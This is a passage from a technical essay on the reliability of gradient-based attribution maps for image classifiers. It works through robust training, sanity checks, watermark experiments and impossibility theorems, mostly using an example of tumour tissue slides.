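The distractor's part of the gradient cancels if the last term is the same for every class, which requires the distractor to be independent of the class given the signal, $p(d\mid s,y)=p(d\mid s)$. Connective tissue violates this condition because, at a given nuclear darkness, paler tissue makes a tumour more likely.

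Srinivas and colleagues make a similar mistake about linear models. They say that minimizing the squared error gives zero weight to any feature uncorrelated with the label, which is true when the features are uncorrelated with each other. But in this example, the best weights for predicting $y$ are $(0.74,-0.59)$, which reduce the average squared error from 0.50 with $x_1$ alone to 0.26.

One could define the signal by a linear projection instead of a mask. Choosing $x_1-0.8\,x_2$ as the signal would satisfy the missing condition. But the signal would then include connective tissue, so an auditor could no longer assume that a highlighted feature differs between the classes.

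The derivation also assumes that the mask is the same for every image. In the ten-number example of feature leakage, even the correct log-odds gradient was nonzero in the four positions without a signal. If the mask followed the signal from image to image, those four positions would be in the distractor, and the theorem would wrongly predict a gradient of zero there.

Finally, the classes must share a manifold for their scores to be tangent to it. Suppose all tumour slides lie on the line $x_2=1$ and all healthy slides on the line $x_2=-1$, with $x_1$ varying freely in both classes. The optimal classifier separates them by $x_2$, so its gradient is perpendicular to both lines and thus entirely off the manifold. Under these extra conditions, the theorem reasonably describes an ideal case, but an auditor cannot use it to rule out suppressors.

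### How a robust gradient can resemble the data

The identity at the start of the proof still explains much of the confusion between the two readings. If the classes share a manifold, the gradient and the scores all consist of realistic changes to the image, such as a thicker outline or a darker nucleus, so they can look alike even when they point in different directions.

The heavily stained slide from the first tissue example is $(0,2,0)$ once its border pixel is included. Its tumour score within the manifold is $(1,-2,0)$, and the correct log-odds gradient is $(2,0,0)$. Both are zero at the border pixel, but the angle between them is 63 degrees. The ordinary network's gradient, $(2,0,3)$, looks unlike either. Removing the network's sensitivity to the border pixel makes its gradient look more like the data, but the gradient still describes a decision rule.

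Robust training can also prevent a network from using real evidence. Suppose the border pixel does vary slightly, averaging 0.01 in tumour slides and −0.01 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The optimal log-odds gradient is now $(2,0,50)$. The border pixel gets 25 times the weight of nucleus size because a tiny change in it is informative. Using it raises accuracy from 84.1 to 86.8 per cent, a gain that a robust network has to give up.

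An optimal classifier is therefore not necessarily robust. Srinivas and colleagues avoid this problem by defining optimality for a perturbed version of the data, because class probabilities are undefined outside an exact manifold. In the example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every feature changes the optimal gradient to $(1.6,0,0.08)$ and makes the best classifier robust.

### Three regimes of robustness

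To test their explanation, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at many strengths of robust training. The main comparison covered gradient-norm penalties, randomised smoothing (training on noisy images) and adversarial training, with ten random seeds per setting. They estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code (here 128 numbers) and reconstructs the image from it. Then they compared how much the classifier's output changed under random changes to the image within and outside this space.

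They set these results beside the gradients' visual similarity to diffusion-model scores, which they measured with a metric called LPIPS. All three training methods produced the same sequence:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
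| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below on-manifold sensitivity | Roughly constant | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls sharply | Falling |

Similarity and accuracy also fell on a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images when Srinivas and colleagues made the networks excessively robust.

The sequence fits their prediction that off-manifold sensitivity is easy to remove, unlike on-manifold sensitivity. But a network can cross from the first regime to the second, and so count as robust off the manifold, while most of its gradient still lies off the manifold. The two kinds of change had the same length, but the off-manifold space had 2,944 dimensions and the tangent space had 128. A gradient spread evenly across all dimensions would be equally sensitive to both kinds of change, yet 96 per cent of its squared length would lie off the manifold. For half of the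 squared length to lie on the manifold, the network would have to respond about 4.8 times as strongly to on-manifold changes as to off-manifold ones.

The measurements also don't fully support the name "Bayes-aligned". Nobody knows the optimal classifier for CIFAR-10, so Srinivas and colleagues used the score as a stand-in, reasoning that both lie on the same data manifold. But the 63-degree example shows that two gradients can share a manifold and still emphasize different features. The theorem also concerns log-probabilities, while the measured gradients came from logits, which can contain a shift.

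In a smaller experiment, Srinivas and colleagues used images like those in BlockMNIST, but with a letter A as the distractor instead of the null block. They added noise to either the digit or the letter. The ordinary ResNet-18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger after adversarial training. This supports the claim that robust networks ignore distractors. But the letter shared no noise with the digit, so it could not act as a suppressor, and the experiment doesn't test the missing condition.

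### Edges in the test image

A robust network's gradient may resemble the object partly because of the outlines in the test image. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured edge strength at each pixel of 10,000 ImageNet pictures and correlated its logarithm with that of the absolute logit gradient. All the networks were Swin transformers, a type of image classifier. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

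| Training | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78 | 51.58 | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 56.16 | +0.56 |
| Rewarding gradients that follow edges | 76.80 | 35.02 | +0.61 |

Gradients were largest in flat regions for the ordinary network and on edges for the robust ones. Adversarial training and the gradient-norm penalty gave the same correlation, although training with the penalty used no altered images. This supports the view that the effect comes from robustness in general.

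The manifold explanation predicts a positive correlation. Shifting a photograph sideways by a fraction of a pixel is a realistic change, and it alters pixel values only where neighboring pixels differ in brightness, as they do at edges. Adding faint speckles to a clear sky is an unrealistic change. A network that responds mainly to realistic changes should therefore have larger gradients at edges than in smooth areas.

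This also weakens the case for the density reading. Computing a picture's edges requires neither a classifier nor any knowledge of the picture's class. If a robust gradient resembles the output of a diffusion model, some of the similarity may exist only because both follow the same outlines. Comparing the score with a plain edge map would show how much of the similarity comes from edges. The correlation of 0.56 means that edges account for only about a third of the variation in the logarithm of the gradient.

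In the last row of the table, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues rewarded the network when its logit gradient pointed in the same direction as the edge map. The network reached 62 per cent of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieves, without an explicit penalty on the gradient's size. Image-like gradients can therefore cause robustness as well as result from it. A developer could also use this method to give a network sharp, plausible maps, so a sharp map is poor evidence that the network relies on sensible features.

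### Where the gradients lead from random noise

If a robust network modeled the distribution of a class's images well, following its gradient from random noise should lead to something like a real image. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks this way. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient of a class's log-probability until the class's probability exceeded 0.9. They call the set of all inputs above this threshold the network's perceptual manifold for the class.

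They then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images varied in, using a measure that gives more weight to directions with more variance. Real images of one class varied in about 10. The figure was about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 250 for the most robust networks. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of real images only slightly better than chance.

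Salvatore and colleagues found a few recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer in a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, all from classes with 80 to 140 dimensions. They found none in a network with 43 per cent robust accuracy. The crude image generation that robust classifiers are known for therefore does not work from random starting points in most of these networks.

This result doesn't contradict the 2023 experiments, which measured gradients at real images. A network can respond sensibly to small changes in a photograph and still assign high confidence to inputs that look nothing like one. The threshold also makes the comparison harsh, because robust networks typically assign only 60 to 70 per cent probability to the correct class of a real test image. A typical real image would therefore fall outside the set that Salvatore and colleagues sampled. In ordinary networks, the search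 ended close to its random starting point, so much of the dimensionality probably comes from the starting noise. Even so, the result is strong evidence against treating a robust classifier as a reliable model of $p(x\mid y)$ over the whole input space.

### Robust gradients in image generation

Robust gradients are useful for building generative models, even if the classifiers themselves are poor density models. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues (2026) used such gradients to correct a flow-matching model, which turns random noise into an image through a series of small steps. They ran the model backwards from real images to get examples of good intermediate images at each step, then trained a classifier to tell these from the images the model produces when run forwards.

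Bayes' rule shows why the gradient of such a classifier helps. If $p_{\text{back}}$ and $p_{\text{forw}}$ are the densities of the two kinds of intermediate image, the gradient of the ideal log-odds is

$$\nabla\log p_{\text{back}}(x)-\nabla\log p_{\text{forw}}(x)$$

The gradient of the decision rule points towards what the good images have and the generated ones lack. Following it improves images because the two classes differ in how realistic they are.

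Bojan and colleagues evaluated the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 4.34 to 3.57 with one correction and to 3.47 with five. A network trained directly to estimate the score did slightly better, with 3.45 after one correction. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients became unstable, and additional corrections did not consistently help. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) uses non-robust classifiers and includes a running average to stabilise the guidance.

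### Counterfactuals for ordinary networks

A counterfactual explanation shows a modified input that the classifier would label differently. For an ordinary network, the smallest change that alters the label is usually invisible. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary classifier but use a separate robust network to measure the size of changes.

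Their method uses a generative network $g$, which turns a short code $z$ into an image:

1. Find the code of the input image and the code of a real image from the desired class $y'$.
2. Connect them by a path of codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$, and adjust the path so that the robust network's activations change as little as possible from one image to the next.
3. Release the end of the path and minimise the loss below, regularly moving the end closer to the input while the classifier $f$ still assigns the desired class.

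$$E_{\text{robust}}(z_0,\dots,z_T)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(g(z_T)),y'\big)$$

The first term adds up the squared changes in the robust network's activations along the path. The classifier the user wants to explain appears only in the second term.

Zaher and colleagues tested the method on VGG-19 classifiers, with photographs of animals, faces and plant leaves. On the animal pictures, it changed the label in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 92 to 98 for four earlier methods. The average perceptual change, measured with a robust version of LPIPS, was 0.17, compared with 0.53 for the best earlier method. One earlier method changed the pixels less, measured by Euclidean distance, but its results mostly looked like the original image with a different label.

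These convincing-looking results partly describe the robust network rather than the classifier being explained. Suppose an ordinary tumour classifier relies on a pixel pattern too faint to see. The method is designed to avoid changes people can't see, so it returns a slide with smaller nuclei instead, as long as the classifier labels that slide healthy. The slide correctly shows one way to change the decision, but it doesn't show that the classifier normally uses nucleus size, and the auditor would miss the faint pattern.

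Starting from a real healthy slide adds to this problem. Any accurate classifier will label that slide as healthy, so two classifiers with different rules may produce similar paths. The label can still change at different points on those paths, and the final images can differ. Running the method on several classifiers with known, different rules would show whether its explanations distinguish between them.

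### Explaining a network without robust training

A noisy gradient map of an ordinary network can be correct. The network may be sensitive to tiny changes scattered across the image, as its failure under adversarial attack suggests. A clearer map from a robustly trained copy would explain the copy rather than the original network. In experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the ordinary network was 84 per cent accurate and the adversarially trained one 77 per cent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7 per cent of the images. A hospital that wants the clearer maps to explain its diagnoses has to make those diagnoses with the robust network and accept any loss of accuracy.

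SmoothGrad has a milder version of the same problem. When it keeps the signs of the gradients, its map equals the gradient of a smoothed network:

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb E\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The map therefore describes the average output over noisy copies of the slide, while the hospital uses the output for the slide itself. Smoothing also doesn't remove every unrealistic sensitivity. For the network with log-odds $2x_1+3x_3$, SmoothGrad still returns $(2,0,3)$ because the slope is the same everywhere, and only training can remove the weight on the border pixel.

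An auditor could instead split the ordinary network's log-odds gradient into its on-manifold and off-manifold parts. In the border-pixel example, these are $(2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,3)$. The first describes how the network responds to differences that occur between real slides. The second describes a weakness that a new scanner could expose. A scanner that brightened the border pixel by one unit would raise the log-odds of tumour by 3 on every slide.

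Splitting the map this way requires an estimate of the tangent space, for example from an autoencoder trained on slides from the same hospital. The autoencoder may fail to reproduce small details, such as the texture inside a nucleus, and the split would wrongly count them as unrealistic. The auditor should therefore keep both parts of the map and check a few of the supposedly unrealistic changes with a pathologist.

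## Attribution maps that follow the test image more than the model

A heat map can show crisp nuclei even if the network has learned nothing about nuclei, because some attribution methods copy parts of the image into the map. Several multiply gradients by the pixel values. Others change the backward pass in a way that partly reconstructs the image.

### Multiplying by the pixel values

Gradient times input gives pixel $i$ the score $x_ig_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient. Suppose the gradient is pure noise, equally strong everywhere. The average absolute score is then

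$$\mathbb E|x_ig_i|=|x_i|\,\mathbb E|g_i|$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input scales each pixel's attribution by the pixel's value, so the map is a speckled copy of the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) multiplied a fixed image by random vectors and found that the structure of the image dominated the result, especially when most of its pixels were zero. Nielsen and colleagues describe the image in this product as a filter that does not depend on the model.

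Integrated Gradients has the same weakness because it multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. LRP-ε, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, also has this weakness because it is nearly the same as gradient times input in ReLU networks.

The map also depends on how the software stores colours. Suppose 0 means black and 1 means white, and a tissue slide has a dark nucleus pixel with value 0.2 and a pale background pixel with value 0.9. If the slopes of the log-odds are −1 for the nucleus and 0.3 for the background, gradient times input gives −0.2 and 0.27, which makes the background look more important.

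Suppose the laboratory instead stores the same slide with 0 for white and 1 for black. The pixel values become 0.8 for the nucleus and 0.1 for the background. A network with sign-reversed first-layer weights and adjusted offsets makes the same predictions, with slopes of 1 and −0.3. The scores become 0.8 and −0.03, so the nucleus looks about 27 times as important as the background. The absolute gradients are 1 and 0.3 under both conventions.

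### The input-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, turned this kind of dependence into a test. They add the same vector $m$ to every input and change the offset of each first-layer unit from $b$ to $b-w^{\top}m$. The unit then receives the same total as before:

$$w^{\top}(x+m)+b-w^{\top}m=w^{\top}x+b$$

The predictions, the gradient and everything above the first layer stay the same, so a map that describes the network should too. But gradient times input changes by $m_ig_i$ at each pixel $i$.

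One experiment compared two networks trained on handwritten digits, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other using values from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3 per cent accurate. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not, because it gives no credit to pixels with value zero. Those pixels are the black background for the first network and the white strokes of the digit for the second, so in the second network all the credit goes to darker pixels.

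Integrated Gradients also failed with a baseline of zeros, but it passed with a black baseline, because black moves from 0 to −1 along with the data. When the shift was a picture of checkered boxes instead of a constant, the boxes appeared in the maps for both baselines. Adding the boxes to the baseline would cancel them, but only someone who knew about the shift would think to do that.

One can even choose the shift to produce a particular map. To give pixel $i$ the score $s_i$ on one chosen image, set

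$$m_i=\frac{s_i}{g_i}-x_i$$

wherever the gradient is not zero. Kindermans and colleagues built a shift of this sort from a hand-drawn cat. Nobody would do this to an honest tumour classifier, but subtracting the average colour from every image is a common preparation step, and it is also a shift.

### Backward passes that rebuild the image

Like guided backpropagation, the older deconvolution method from Zeiler and Fergus discards negative signals at every ReLU, but it ignores whether the unit was active for the image. Both methods produce much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient.

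Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why, starting with an untrained convolutional network. Take a small image patch $y$ and a filter $w$ whose weights are random normal numbers with standard deviation $c$. The filter responds to the patch only if $w^{\top}y>0$. Averaging over many filters and counting only those that respond gives

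$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1(w^{\top}y>0)\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

The filters that respond to the patch all point partly in its direction. Averaging them cancels their differences in other directions, so the average looks like the patch.

For each image patch, the backward pass adds up the filters that responded, each multiplied by a signal from the layer above. In the plain gradient, about half of these signals are negative, so the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, and the sum becomes a copy of the patch. Together, these copies reproduce the image, whatever class the map is supposed to explain. The formula also implies that every patch returns at the same strength, so faint texture is amplified.

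The maps can copy the image because convolutional filters are small. In an untrained network, 64 filters gave a better copy of a photograph than 70,000 hidden units that each took the whole picture as input. Deconvolution, which also counts filters that did not respond, produces noise in the simplest network. Adding max-pooling, a common layer that passes on only the largest value in each small area, restores the picture because it mostly selects filters that did respond.

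Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet recover only part of the image from a trained network, because trained filters pass on only some patches, mainly those with edges. In a trained VGG-16, the guided backpropagation map was still nearly the same whichever class it was computed for. Nie and colleagues also changed a picture of a panda invisibly so that the network labeled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed.

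Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation produce nearly the same map for every class, but for a different reason. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied a rule that divides each unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions. Every layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and after many such multiplications, every starting vector points in nearly the same direction.

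Suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30 per cent to the second. The second passes 40 per cent to the first unit below and 60 per cent to the second.

| Layers passed | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

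The difference between the two maps shrinks to 30 per cent of its previous size at every layer, so after ten layers they agree to five decimal places. Any remaining detail comes from the layers closest to the image.

Sixt and colleagues saw this in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same. LRP-αβ, which weights positive and negative contributions separately, still converged with its most common settings, $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. PatternAttribution also converged, which is a further problem for the claim that it shows what a deep network detects. DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference image, did not converge, because it mixes positive and negative relevance. It did converge when they removed the mixing.

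Zheng, Sang and Xu defend these maps in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025). They extend the recovery result to more kinds of random weights and show that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation have a common form. They argue that the maps contain the input information a network uses, rather than a score for each pixel, and point out that deleting the highlighted pixels changes predictions.

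This reading makes some sense for a trained network, whose filters discard part of the picture. However, the paper's theorem covers networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no rule, yet its map still shows the picture, so a recognisable object in a map is not evidence that the network learned to use that object.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a classifier's trained weights with random ones to see whether the attribution map changes. They randomised the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 block by block, starting from the output, and did the same with smaller networks trained on digits and clothing.

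Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the model's layers were randomised from the top down, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but the ranking by signed value lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

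"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set. Such networks have no useful rule for new images. Their guided backpropagation maps still gave positive relevance to most of a digit, and an analyst could have mistaken their Integrated Gradients maps for those of a properly trained network.

The shift test and the randomisation check catch different faults:

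| Method | Same predictions, shifted pixel values | Randomised weights |
|---|---|---|
| What a map of the model should do | Stay the same | Change |
| Plain gradient | Stays the same | Changes |
| Gradient times input | Changes | Signs change, absolute values stay similar |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | Changes | Signs change, absolute values stay similar |
| Guided backpropagation | Stays the same | Hardly changes |

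Guided backpropagation passes the shift test because the same units are active before and after the shift. Only the plain gradient passes both.

A network's architecture alone can put some of the image's structure into the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over the whole image. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to neighbouring positions where the filter responded. In a flat area, the filter tends to respond at all of the neighbouring positions or at none, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, it responds at only some of them, and the gradient changes. The map therefore shows edges for almost any filter, trained or not.

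Later work has questioned how much the randomisation check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. Binder and colleagues, as summarised by Zheng and colleagues, showed that randomising from the top down tends to leave large activations large, so they continue to dominate the map. A method may therefore fail partly because of how the check works.

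Passing the check also proves little, because a map can depend on the weights and still mostly show the input. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a new image classifier, found that its maps changed, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Testing whether the maps mostly show the input requires comparing networks that have learned different things.

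### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made this comparison with 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They placed a translucent watermark near the top of some pictures and trained three groups of small convolutional networks:

- In the class-linked group, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced group, half of each had it.
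- In the third group, no training picture had it.

Each group contained 25 networks, one for each combination of five random divisions of the data and five sets of starting weights. The table gives their AUROC, the probability that a network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat (0.5 for guessing).

| Training pictures | Class-linked test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
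|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUROC of the class-linked networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, so these networks had clearly been using it. On the class-linked test, the watermark alone would give an AUROC of 0.80. The balanced networks did equally well on all three tests.

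Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods. These were Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ and Gradient SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over random points. They took absolute values and divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average importance of any pixel:

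$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\text{mean importance in the watermark}}{\text{mean importance in the whole image}}$$

A value of 1 means the watermark pixels are no more important than the rest. The watermark covers 12 per cent of the picture, so at a value of 2 it gets about a quarter of the total importance.

| Method | Class-linked networks | Balanced networks | Networks that never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
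| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

These averages are for pictures with the watermark. Without it, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. The averages are near 2 in every group, and the highest come from networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, scored 1.7, and the raw pixel values scored 1.4.

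The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in these scores, depending on the method, while whether the training watermarks were class-linked or balanced explained 2 to 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow conspicuous features of the test image and depend little on what the network learned.

The 2 to 3 per cent figure understates how much the networks differ, because it pools pictures with and without watermarks, and the large difference between those two kinds of picture accounts for most of the variation. The published averages and standard errors imply that among pictures with the watermark, the difference in training explains more, though still only roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in scores for the four methods other than Deconvolution. Those scores are averages over five networks, so the share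 for a single network would be lower.

Some of the importance in the third group may also be correct. These networks had never seen a watermark, and their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when watermarks appeared in the class-linked test, so the unfamiliar shape must have affected their decisions. Even the balanced networks may use the watermark as a suppressor, to correct the pixels it covers. Every test picture existed with and without the watermark, so the study could have used a better measure, the change in each network's log-odds when the watermark is added. If that change was much larger in the class-linked networks, the maps failed to show a real difference.

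The best-known success of attribution maps is the discovery that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as that study, and the maps from their class-linked networks also highlighted a watermark. This was correct, because those networks did rely on it. But an auditor who saw the same highlight in a map from a balanced network would have wrongly concluded that this network relied on the watermark too.

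### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

The watermark brightened the area it covered and added sharp edges. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The inverted images contain the same information, and the networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. The AUROC of the class-linked networks again fell when the link was removed, from 0.92 to 0.78.

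Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned less importance to the watermarked area when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same, except in the networks trained without watermarks, where nothing visibly changed. All three methods multiply by the pixel values, and a bright watermark now had values close to zero. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, which use modified backward passes, mostly still highlighted the watermark, as did the edge detector.

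The class-linked networks still used the watermark to tell dogs from cats, yet three popular methods gave it less importance than they gave the same area without one. This is the most worrying result for an auditor, who might find the shortcut under one colour convention and miss it under the other.

In a second study, Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-linked version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The AUROC of the class-linked networks fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures, so these networks relied heavily on lightness.

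In the class-linked data, a dark picture was as good a clue to the class as a bright one, so a map of the learned rule should make lightness important in both. Four of the methods instead gave lightness more importance in bright pictures than in dark ones, however the network had been trained. We would expect this pattern from multiplying by the lightness value.

Deconvolution, which earlier theorists had dismissed as image recovery, was the only method here to treat dark and bright pictures as equally good clues. In the class-linked networks, it gave lightness slightly more importance for both than for normal pictures. In the other networks, it showed no visible difference. It did no better than the other methods with watermarks. Training also had some effect on the other methods' maps. The gap in lightness importance between dark and bright pictures was wider in the class-linked networks,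 most clearly with LRP-αβ.

### How far the watermark results reach

The study did not include the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. The plain gradient is not multiplied by the image and passes both of the earlier tests, so it may separate the three groups of networks better. It would probably still show some of the watermark's edges, for the reason the one-filter network illustrates.

Taking absolute values also puts several methods at a disadvantage. In the randomisation check, the signs in Integrated Gradients maps depended on the weights much more than the absolute values did. The watermark should raise the "dog" score in every picture for a class-linked network, but should not favour either animal for a balanced one. Summing the signed contributions inside the watermark might therefore have distinguished the two networks. It would also be a fairer test of Integrated Gradients,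 because completeness is a property of signed sums.

All the networks had the same basic design, with three convolutional layers, and the pictures were at most 224 pixels wide. Clark and colleagues used the default settings of each method, as many practitioners do. They didn't control the animals and vehicles, which may have received as much importance as the watermarks in some pictures.

In some images, such as tissue slides containing cancerous cells, the informative structures stand out visually. If an attribution map highlights large, dark nuclei, the network may rely on them, or the method may highlight dark, sharp-edged objects in any slide. To tell these apart, an auditor could run the same method on a network trained with shuffled diagnoses. If that map also highlights the nuclei, the first map is not evidence that the original network uses them.

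## What an auditor can conclude from an attribution map

An auditor who sees a red patch over the nuclei might conclude any of four things: that the network uses nuclei at all, that the nuclei determined this diagnosis, that nuclei differ between tumour and healthy tissue, or that changing them would change the diagnosis. Some of these can be true while others are false. For example, nuclei may differ between the classes even if the network ignores them. The auditor therefore has to decide which conclusion to test before choosing a map.

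### Four audit questions

| Question | Quantity to compute | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network use the feature at all? | Log-odds gradient for many images | A shift common to all logits, if the auditor differentiates only one of them | The slope is flat in the inspected images, or the feature doesn't occur in them |
| Did the feature decide this case? | Integrated Gradients of the log-odds, with a baseline that lacks the feature | Conspicuous parts of the image, if the baseline is all black | Dark features, which match a black baseline |
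| Does the feature carry class information in the data? | None from the network alone; the pattern, if the auditor also has data | A suppressor variable | An informative feature that the network ignores |
| Would changing the feature change the decision? | Log-odds gradient for a tiny change, boundary normal for a larger one | A change that no real image could undergo | The slope changes before the boundary, or another feature provides the same evidence |

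A network may use nucleus size on every slide, yet make the same diagnosis without that feature on a slide with many other signs of cancer. To say how much a feature contributed to one prediction, the auditor must first specify how the image would differ in the comparison. For example, shrinking the nuclei can give a different result from removing them.

A feature can also contribute to a decision even if removing it alone changes nothing. Suppose a hospital prints a mark in two corners of an X-ray, with brightnesses $m_1$ and $m_2$ between 0 and 1, and the marks add $2\min(1,m_1+m_2)$ to the log-odds. If both are fully bright, removing either one has no effect, because the other still adds 2. Integrated Gradients with an unmarked baseline gives each mark a contribution of 1. An auditor who removes only one mark at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

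### Equal attributions for networks that behave differently

The contributions from Integrated Gradients add up to a definite total, which makes the method attractive for audits. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such a total can give no information about how a network responds to small changes in a feature.

If an X-ray's only feature is a mark of brightness 1, and the baseline has no mark, completeness makes the mark's attribution equal to the log-odds at brightness 1 minus the log-odds at brightness 0. The mark can therefore have the same attribution in very different networks, as long as this difference is the same.

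| Log-odds as the mark gets brighter | Integrated Gradients | Slope at brightness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise steadily from 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rise to 2 at half brightness, then stay there | 2 | 0 |
| Rise to 4 at half brightness, then fall to 2 | 2 | −4 |

Dimming the mark slightly would lower the log-odds in the first network, leave them unchanged in the second, and raise them in the third.

The theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is linear if, when a network adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values the auditor is asking about, and that the possible networks can combine any behaviour inside that range with simple linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

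Suppose the auditor uses the attribution to decide whether a feature has a certain effect near the image. Bilodeau and colleagues define sensitivity as the lowest probability of detecting the effect in any network that has it. Specificity is the lowest probability of clearing any network that does not. For every decision rule based only on the attribution,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

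A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for both. The proof constructs a network that combines any chosen behaviour near the image with any chosen attribution. Two networks can therefore behave in opposite ways but have the same attribution, so the rule cannot distinguish them. The plain gradient distinguishes all three networks in the table, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects sensitivity to a small enough change.

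The theorem is about worst-case networks, which ordinary training might never produce. The paper therefore also tests ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, five with tabular data and three with small images. Each test changed a single feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output responded. The attributions were then used to predict whether the response was large and whether raising the feature raised the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

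The image result may understate how useful attribution maps are in an audit, because each feature was a single pixel. An auditor usually asks about a whole region, whose pixels change together and have a much larger effect than a single pixel does.

However, if the baseline is the same X-ray with the mark removed, the total measures exactly the effect of removing the mark. The auditor can also get this number without a map, by running the network on both images and comparing the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct tests when no attribution method is reliable for the task.

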